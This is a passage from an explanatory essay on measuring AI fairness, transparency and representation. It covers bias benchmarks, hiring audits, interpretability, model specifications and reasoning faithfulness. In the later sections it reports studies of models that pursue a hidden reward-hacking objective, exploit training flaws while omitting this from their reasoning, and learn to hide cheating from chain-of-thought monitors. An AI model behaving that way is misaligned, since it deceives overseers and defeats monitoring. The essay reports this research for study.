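Each percentage is calculated for a single model, so it does not show that format matters more than the choice of model. A percentage can also be high when scores barely change, as long as repeated runs give nearly identical results.

The size of the changes is more informative. On BBQ questions about physical appearance, GLM 4.7 Flash's bias score ranged from almost zero (−0.002) to 0.122, on a scale from −1 to 1. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 57-fold difference with a change of sign, which sounds more dramatic than it is. They compare each model's most biased score with its least biased one, so a change of sign shows clear bias in one format and almost none in another, not strong biases in opposite directions. The newest commercial models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no changes of sign in this comparison.

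Scores on Difference-Awareness varied much more. On questions about affirmative action, Gemma 2 9B identified relevant differences 2 per cent of the time in one format and 83 per cent in another. GPT-5.5's score ranged from 26 to 55 per cent on questions about which of two phrases is more harmful. In the four categories for which Tang and colleagues plotted rankings, models routinely moved between the top and the bottom when the format changed. A buyer who compared two models in only one format could easily choose the less fair one.

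Free-form writing has a similar problem. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one model on prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women. At a threshold of 5 per cent stereotyped words, an auditor who asked for stories would have flagged the model for all four groups, while one who asked for personnel memos would have flagged it for none. They recommend publishing a "Fairness Card" that lists the prompts, settings and scoring methods behind each result. The card would also report refusals. Many audits discard these, so they miss cases where a model refuses to write about one group more often than another.

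Translating a fairness test is not enough to adapt it to another country, because the best-known benchmarks use American social categories. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, designed a test for Iraq that compares, for example, how models treat students from Karbala and Dhi Qar. When they reviewed their 58 draft questions, 24 of the 25 groups of related questions failed at least one check. Swapping a single word sometimes broke Arabic grammar, so a model might have reacted to the mistake instead of the social group. They have not yet tested any models.

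### Testing models in conversation

Tang and colleagues propose observing how models behave in a discussion instead of scoring their answers. They give two copies of a model the same benchmark question and assign one of them an identity, such as "You are a Black physician". When the two disagree, the researchers record how often each copy adopts the other's previous answer. If a copy does this less often when told it is Black than when told it is white, the identity has changed its behaviour on a question where identity should not matter.

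One study collected 8 million transcripts from eight models and looked for effects that appeared on all three benchmarks it used. Giving a model a human identity made it hold its position more firmly in 10 of the 48 combinations of model and identity, and never made it give way more on all three benchmarks. "Black" and "Older" accounted for most of these cases. In six comparisons, models held their positions more firmly when assigned a disadvantaged identity than when assigned its counterpart, such as female instead of male. Effects of the other speaker's identity were rarer. Only GLM 4.7 Flash consistently gave way more to a speaker described as Black than to one described as white.

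Agreement across three benchmarks makes these results more credible than a single score would. But most combinations showed no consistent effect, and the conversations took place between copies of one model with no human user. All eight models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the method has not been tried on the leading commercial systems. Tang and colleagues used just one prompt format. They argue that its effect cancels out when they compare two identities, but this holds only if the format affects both identities equally, which they did not test. It is also unclear whom a model harms by becoming more stubborn when playing an older person, so this method too has to show construct validity.

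### Hidden associations

A model may reject stereotypes when asked about them directly but still rely on them in other tasks. Bai and colleagues tested this by adapting the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with social groups. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels after each word. For each label, they calculated the share of its words that fit the stereotype for that group. The bias score is the sum of the two shares minus 1, where 0 means no bias and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype.

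In one example, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another example, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1.

Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The most extreme scores may partly reflect the use of "black" and "white" as colour words, since the bias weakened but did not disappear when the test used African names.

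They then asked models to make decisions. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post. Decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word associations. GPT-4 had probably done so well on earlier decision questions because they each involved only one person, whereas these tasks made the model divide two roles between two people.

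The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. A later survey, *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025), similarly attributes good results on explicit tests to developers' guardrails and warns that implicit bias can remain. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that reducing explicit bias may leave implicit associations unchanged. Explicit tests would then be a clearly mis-specified criterion, because developers could improve a model's score without removing the bias.

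### Which groups do hiring models favour?

Hidden bias need not follow the familiar stereotypes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran an experiment on 14 models that economists had previously run on employers. They created pairs of applicants who were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, matched them with real job advertisements, and asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. A second set of pairs compared men with women. Results for four of the models show the range:

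| Model | Racial gap in invitations | Gender gap in invitations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points in favour of white names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points in favour of Black names | 2.12 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that favoured white names, and its gap was larger than the 1.6 points that economists had found among large American employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training caused the reversal, which fits OpenAI's finding that post-training alters bias. But Gao's team did not test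 this explanation, and they had only one model from 2023.

Other audits also find a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test with real, anonymised CVs in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. The evidence on race is less clear. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's names. Averaging scores across both sexes could hide such a penalty. Evidence from India is also mixed. One study found that models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

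The audits by Bai and Gao, which seem to contradict each other, asked models for different decisions. Gao and colleagues had models judge each applicant separately and answer in one word, while Bai and colleagues had them choose between people. A company might use a model either way, and a model that passes one audit may not pass the other. Comparisons also introduce errors, because models tend to favour candidates based on the order in which they appear. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2026 audit in which ties and order effects were about as large as the demographic effects the audit was meant to measure. An auditor should therefore present each pair in both orders.

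### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Most of these tests count any difference between groups as bias. This approach can go wrong, as it did in February 2024 when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Gemini varied people's race and gender even when a request specified a historical setting in which almost everyone had been a white man. Variety is a reasonable aim when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, but here it made the pictures inaccurate. Anthis and colleagues note that outsiders could not tell how the system had turned text requests into these images, which made the cause hard to identify.

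In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research often wrongly equates fairness with treating all groups alike. Of the 37 language model benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for doing so. They built the Difference-Awareness benchmark to test whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently. It has eight sets of 2,000 questions, and in half of each set the right answer depends on the group. One question asks whether a clothing shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. It may refuse the cap, but US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

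Wang and colleagues use two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions with a relevant difference between groups on which the model picks the correct group. *Contextual awareness* falls when the model favours a group on questions without a relevant difference. Suppose a model picks the correct group on 600 of 1,000 questions with a relevant difference, and wrongly favours a group on 200 of another 1,000 without one. Its difference awareness is 60 per cent, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75 per cent. A model that always treated groups alike would score zero on difference awareness but could do very well on a conventional benchmark.

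GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95 per cent on the conventional tests but seldom above 75 per cent on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation might answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to recognise differences also led them to draw distinctions where none were relevant.

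Half of the eight sets concern values instead of facts, and their answers are open to dispute. If Black Americans are under-represented in an occupation, for example, the benchmark counts it as wrong to say that no group needs extra recruitment. An opponent of affirmative action would reject that judgment, so a low score could reflect political disagreement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise people to choose the sets that match their values rather than average all eight. The factual sets are better evidence that equal treatment can be a mistake.

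Models may be able to recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by asking whether group membership should matter in a given case before asking for a decision. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, which suggests that earlier scores partly reflected how researchers had asked. However, the study used only the four question sets about values, and correcting a model's answer to the first question did not always improve its decision.

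## What can transparency show about a system's values?

Looking inside a system can reveal faults that tests of its answers miss. In the mid-1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, although they are at much higher risk without hospital care. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read that model's rules.

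### The pneumonia model

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern in the data was real. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld care from people who badly needed it.

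Accuracy scores could not reveal this. Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care, but 20 per cent would die at home. A model that predicts 5 per cent will match both the training and test records, because the patients in both received intensive care. The extra deaths would occur only after the hospital started following the model.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. (The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the neural network's error about asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant patients also received aggressive care, for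 instance, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was both readable and accurate. It adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to a scale on which the contributions add up. Each f_j is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each f_ij is a heat map for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. A doctor can inspect any of these and delete or redraw the ones that look wrong. The model scored 0.857 on the pneumonia data, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which are hard to read. It had learned the same rule about asthma. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered risk, possibly for the same reason. The original project had missed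 these two patterns.

Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model would work well for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients receive, while a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk without that care. Reading the model shows what it has learned, but people still have to compare that with what they want.

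Readable models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted hospital readmissions, had over 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that added most to the patient's risk, but they did not try to examine the whole model.

### Four kinds of transparency

Large language models have far too many parameters for anyone to read them this way. People who call for transparency in these systems may mean any of four things.

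| Kind | What it consists of | Who mainly learns from it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Published documents about a system's data, tests, limits and intended values | Customers, regulators and the public | What the developer intends, and how the system did on past tests |
| Explanation | Reasons for a single decision | The person affected, or the person using the system | An approximate account of that decision |
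| Interpretability | Study of the model's internal workings | Researchers with access to those workings | Some causes of behaviour in the cases they study |
| Reasoning text | What a model writes before it answers | The developer, and users who can see the text | Some of the influences on that answer |

All four can provide evidence about how a system will behave in a new situation, but none of them guarantees it.

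### What companies disclose

Much of what developers disclose is in model cards and system cards. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is usually longer and covers safety testing of a product or a major model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers tests for sabotage, dangerous capabilities and whether the model can tell that it is being tested. It reports that the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as its predecessor's, though some kinds had increased. These results are evidence about behaviour as well as intentions, but the developer chose the tests and wrote up the results.

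*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered information on the other six. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

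The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models were used and with what effects. They often published test results but seldom gave outsiders enough detail to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorization.

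Part of the fall may come from changes in the Index itself. As Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators and also added companies. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

The Index is a weak guide to a system's values because only a few of its indicators, such as those on prohibited model behaviours and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), cover how the model is supposed to act. A company also earns points for disclosing its water use, its organisation chart and the cost of its model. It could score well by fully documenting a model that serves its users badly. Wan and colleagues designed the Index to measure companies' openness, so this would be a fault only if someone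 used the Index to test alignment.

### Published statements of values

Some companies also publish the values they want their models to have. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and uses it in training. The January 2026 version generally favours cultivating good judgement in a model over giving it clear rules.

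OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people to read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Some rules are fixed, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb. Others are defaults that users can change, so a user who asks for insults as a joke can have them. The Spec also includes sample answers. For example, when a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

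That example reveals a value judgement that a reader could dispute and that a list of training data would not show. OpenAI says a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". A model that lectures the tobacco entrepreneur has departed from OpenAI's intentions, but if it writes the plan, critics who object are disagreeing with the policy.

Published principles can still leave the intended behaviour unclear. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), objected to an earlier version of Anthropic's approach because it left the model to balance conflicting principles, so readers could not tell what the model was supposed to do in those cases. More detailed rules do not fully solve this problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that forced models to trade one principle against another,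 and found thousands of cases in which a specification contradicted itself or could be read in more than one way.

### Do models follow the published rules?

Both companies acknowledge that their models may not behave as described. OpenAI's Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI also says training can fail because it cannot cover every situation, and because a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

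OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested them on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, itself one of the models tested, scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test gives every prompt the same weight, however important or common the situation. The test also uses everyday requests and does not try to trick the model.

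Outsiders have tested how consistently models follow their developers' published guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025) found a gap of nearly 20 per cent between companies. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude and wrote four tests for each rule, ranging from a plain request to one that put pressure on the model to break the rule. On rules worded with terms such as "must", GPT-4o failed 36.2 per cent of the tests based on the Model Spec. Claude Sonnet failed 3.4 per cent of those based on the constitution, and Claude Haiku failed none.

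These figures exaggerate the difference between the companies, because the Model Spec seems harder to satisfy. The two Claude models each failed about 19 per cent of the tests based on it. GPT-4o was also more than a year older than the version of the Spec that Rhodes and Singer used. On a smaller set of the same tests, GPT-4o failed 41.5 per cent and the newer GPT-5.5 failed 31.7 per cent, so age explains only part of the result.

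The exact rates are also uncertain because they depend on which model judges the answers. Rhodes and Singer used a Claude model. When they had two other companies' models judge a sample, GPT-4o's failure rate was 22.5 per cent with one and 42.5 per cent with the other, though the ranking of the models barely changed. Their method also tended to drop qualifications from rules, which would make models appear to break the rules more often. But Rhodes and Singer still found a weakness that everyday requests could miss. GPT-4o's compliance score was 21 percentage points lower when requests applied pressure than when they were plain, while the Claude models' scores hardly changed.

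A published specification is therefore good evidence of what a company says it wants and weaker evidence of what its model will do. It also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another revision in August 2026, which changed the guidance on relationships with teenagers and on handling false premises.

### Explaining a single decision

A rejected loan applicant may care less about the lender's general principles than about why it refused this application. When nobody can read the model, a common way to explain such a decision is to build a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the best-known version, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016).

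LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a document or hiding patches of a photograph. It runs the copies through the original model and gives more weight to those closest to the real case. It then fits a simple model g to the original model f by minimising

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, π(z) is the weight of each copy, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The result is a short list of features and how much each one seemed to matter.

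But the simple model can mislead. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have a high enough income and no missed payments, and this applicant fails both requirements. Of the four possible copies of the applicant, the lender's model approves only the one with both problems fixed. If all four copies count equally, the best linear surrogate gives each problem a weight of 0.5. This suggests that fixing either problem would get the applicant halfway to approval, but an applicant who raised only their income would still be refused.

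Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, objects to explanations of black box models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, but one that matches it 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. Rudin recommends using readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions.

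Caruana and colleagues' results support Rudin's advice for data with meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure. Their readable model was the most accurate they tried on pneumonia and practically tied for the best on readmissions. The advice is harder to follow for photographs or free text, where no readable model performs as well as a large neural network. Explanations can also expose private information about people in the training data, so there is reason to limit even accurate ones.

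### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In a small but encouraging experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. Of 27 students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted it after seeing only its predictions, and 3 still did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. But these students had relevant training, and anyone could see from the pictures that snow was the wrong thing to look for.

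Larger studies have been less encouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people who used a model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Only some people could see how the model calculated its estimates. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do but worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers thought the extra information might have overloaded them.

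Doctors had similar trouble. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray influenced it. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

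The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s caught their model's mistake by reading a general rule with time to think about it, while Jabbour's clinicians had to infer a rule from pictures of individual cases. Explanations may help more when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced blind trust when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze. Few explanations of medical or lending decisions are easy to check in the way that a highlighted route through a maze is.

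### Looking inside language models

Interpretability researchers try to find the causes of a model's behaviour instead of fitting a simpler model to its outputs. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often label, such as "Texas" or "flattery". Another, the attribution graph, traces how some features affect others as the model produces an answer.

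Interpretability research has shown that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit, and combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It had probably learned to explain addition from human writing, and had learned to perform addition separately.

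The tools are still limited. Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also explains only one answer, so it gives little evidence of how the model will respond to a different request.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their known errors, even when this made its answers worse for people. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it requests, failed.

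This is promising, but the researchers had planted one objective, and the teams knew there was something to find. An ordinary model may have many conflicting tendencies, or a fault that nobody thinks to look for. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, and describes this use as experimental in the model's card. Most outsiders cannot repeat such work on a commercial model because they lack access to its internals, so they have to rely on the company's account.

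### Does reasoning text give the real reasons?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering. Anyone can read this text, so it seems to be a much easier way to learn why a model acts as it does. It is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions the things that influenced the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both did so less often on harder questions.

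In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings with a flaw that the models could exploit to earn a high score. The models learned to exploit it almost every time, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Someone who read only that reasoning would have thought the models were solving the problems honestly.

These figures come from models released in early 2025, and the hints were simple enough for the models to use without writing out any reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning text is more informative when a task is too hard for a model to do without it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. In that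 study, one AI model checked another for cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95 per cent of cases when it could read the reasoning and 60 per cent when it could see only the actions.

A developer therefore learns much more when a model writes that it plans to cheat, which is a good reason to investigate, than when it writes nothing suspicious.

Baker and colleagues also found that rewarding a model for innocent-looking reasoning could make the reasoning text less honest. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing it. Reasoning text can therefore become a mis-specified criterion once developers train models to do well on it. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher Nguyen builds on Onora O'Neill's work to argue that public scrutiny similarly pushes human experts to hide their real reasons and invent others that outsiders will accept. The causes are different in a machine,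 but both experts and models may change the reasons they state when those reasons are judged.

### Seeing, understanding and governing

Even complete and accurate information about a system would not give the public control over it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that seeing a system does not always lead to understanding it, and that understanding it does not always lead to accountability, though people who call for transparency often assume both. A company can bury readers in documents, a system can change after someone inspects it, and people who discover a harm may have no power to stop it. Ananny and Crawford also argue that transparency can shift the burden of finding, interpreting and acting on information onto individuals.

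*Transparent to whom* adds that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a "critical audience". Users who accept a chatbot's terms without reading them are unlikely to provide one. Journalists, regulators or rival companies might, if they have the skill and time to examine what the developer publishes.

The main reply to the objection that the public won't read disclosures is that they make outside audits possible, which can benefit the public anyway. Rhodes and Singer could measure how often GPT-4o broke OpenAI's rules only because OpenAI had published the rules. In the audit of hidden objectives, only the team with the least access failed. The researchers who showed that the health-care algorithm predicted costs instead of medical needs had access to its scores and to patients' records.

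Audits don't always require a company's cooperation. *Gender Shades* detected the errors on darker-skinned women from the programs' outputs alone, but could not establish their cause without the training data.

An audit also needs someone who will act on it. The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their programs after bad publicity, but the people affected had no right to demand those improvements. Published values have the same problem. OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, but its own staff approve the final text. A user who objects to the Spec can complain or stop using ChatGPT, but has no vote on the next version.

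## Do the three criteria conflict with one another?

Improving a system on one criterion can make it worse on another. A model that matches a population's views will also match its prejudices, and a company may have to ask people for their race before it can check whether its system treats them fairly. A few of these conflicts follow from the definitions, but most depend on what the developer builds and how people use it.

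### Stand-ins for values

Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, argue that mathematical definitions of fairness, privacy and transparency capture only part of each value. Researchers developed these definitions in isolation, and a company that satisfies one may wrongly believe it has secured the value itself. A system can score 100 per cent on demographic parity, but in their view there is "no such thing as an ethics score". They describe three kinds of tension:

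- *Within a criterion.* A tool usually can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, as the COMPAS dispute showed.
- *Between criteria.* An explanation of a decision may reveal private information about people in the training data.
- *Between a criterion and its setting.* A definition may work in one setting and do harm in another. If a lender equalises approval rates by lending to people who can't repay, for example, the defaults may leave their group worse off.

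A definition of fairness may also differ from what the public means by the word. In a study that Datta and colleagues cite, people who understood demographic parity better tended to like it less.

Their list includes privacy instead of representation, which is on Christian's list. But privacy affects representation too, because nobody can check whether a dataset represents a group without knowing who belongs to the group.

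The paper presents mathematical proofs, experimental findings and misuse together, although they call for different responses. A developer can correct a bad design, but can avoid a proof's conclusion only by giving up one of its assumptions. Datta and colleagues dislike the phrase "impossibility theorem" because they think it encourages researchers to accept failure.

### Representing a population's prejudices

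Better coverage in the training data rarely conflicts with fairness and often reduces errors for small groups. Conflict with fairness arises when a model represents people's values.

Suppose 30 per cent of a population think men have more right to a job than women, and would always choose a man over an equally qualified woman. Everyone else would choose between them at random. A model that matched this population would choose the man 65 per cent of the time. If it chose men and women equally often, it would no longer match the population.

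Agarwal and colleagues turned survey answers into training examples for PLURAL without removing views they disliked. If a respondent said that bribery was justifiable or that men should have more right to jobs than women, the dataset includes replies that defend that view. Training brought the models closer to their target countries on most cultural dimensions, but hardly changed them on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier safety training may conflict with some countries' views on this subject. They ask whether a model that endorsed unequal rights would be representing a culture faithfully or reproducing a harmful bias, and call this a central challenge for pluralistic alignment.

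Representation and fairness conflict whenever a population holds a prejudice and the model has to act on the population's views, because more representative data would reproduce the prejudice more exactly. A developer can often avoid this by separating the model's descriptions of people's views from its decisions. For example, a sociologist can use a model to find out that 30 per cent of people hold a view, while the developer keeps that view from affecting how the model ranks job applicants.

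Even when a group's views are harmless, the group's average is a poor guide to any one member. If 70 per cent of people in a country prefer to consult their family before changing jobs, a model that assumes this about every user from that country will be wrong about 30 per cent of them. But a model that ignores the country may erase real cultural differences. Agarwal and colleagues think the boundary between representing a group and stereotyping it is ambiguous, and they do not propose a default.

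Their tests could not locate that boundary, because a model that gave every user the stereotypical answer could score close to the country's average and seem typical to evaluators. Better design would help, since a chatbot can ask users what they think instead of guessing from their nationality.

### When explanations hide unfairness

Transparency should make unfairness easier to find. This is partly why US lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit. But the explanations may be less accurate for some groups than for others.

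*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) defines fidelity as how precisely an explanation reflects the original model's predictions. Suppose a simple surrogate model reproduces 92 per cent of a lender's decisions about 900 majority applicants, but only 72 per cent of those about 100 minority applicants. Its average fidelity is 90 per cent, which hides the fact that its fidelity for minority applicants is 18 points lower.

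*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that, on real datasets, the fidelity of explanations for disadvantaged groups was up to 21 per cent lower than the average. In a simulation, larger gaps in fidelity could make people's decisions less accurate for some groups than for others. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who makes systematically worse decisions about one group of patients because the explanations of their cases are worse.

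An explanation can also make an unfair system look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. A dishonest lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves well on the altered copies of their data that LIME feeds it. Datta and colleagues cite research showing that developers can train models to do this. Fairwashing can also happen without dishonesty, because a surrogate may not preserve the fairness properties of the model it imitates.

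Explanations have been less accurate for disadvantaged groups with particular methods and datasets, but no theorem shows that this must happen. Fairwashing is an abuse of those methods. Both problems depend on using one model to approximate another. A readable model, like the one Caruana's team built for pneumonia, avoids them because the model is its own explanation, though it may still be unfair. For systems that nobody can read directly, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends checking the quality of explanations for each subgroup, which would reveal a gap but not close it.

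### Why fairness tests need private data

To calculate a group's error rate, an auditor has to know who belongs to the group. Asking people for their race or religion creates a record that someone could leak or misuse, and the law may forbid asking. Datta and colleagues point out that US credit law limits the demographic information lenders can collect about applicants. They argue that leaving out such data helps discrimination continue.

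Population figures may also become harder to get. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed removing questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 US census, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Without those questions, developers would lose an important benchmark for checking whether a dataset matches the country's racial make-up.

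An auditor needs some information about which groups people belong to, but may not need it for every customer. The people in Sony AI's face dataset volunteered and described themselves, and *Gender Shades* used photographs of politicians. Tests like these can show whether a program works equally well for different groups, but not whether a bank has treated its actual applicants fairly.

One way to protect people whose data a developer does collect is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation. A method f is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

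P(f(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(f(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely, so the result reveals little about that person. A smaller ε gives more privacy and generally requires more noise.

Datta and colleagues cite proofs that this guarantee is incompatible with exact group fairness, except for useless classifiers. Under the formula, a method that might produce a certain classifier from one dataset must have some chance of producing it from any dataset that differs by one person. Changing one person at a time can turn the first dataset into any other, so the method must also have some chance of producing that classifier from data on populations where the classifier is unfair. Only a classifier that treats everyone identically, such as one that approves every applicant, is exactly fair in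 every population.

This theorem concerns exactly equal error rates, so it doesn't rule out a private classifier that is accurate and usually comes close to equal rates.

The practical conflict is an observed pattern. Datta and colleagues cite findings that differential privacy reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups, which have fewer examples to offset the added noise. Requiring equal accuracy for a small group can expose its members, because each person's record then has more influence on the model and may be easier for an attacker to infer. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, describes a three-way trade-off between privacy, fairness and usefulness, and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to fairness. Collecting more data from the small group could ease the trade-off.

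### The dispute over the 2020 US census

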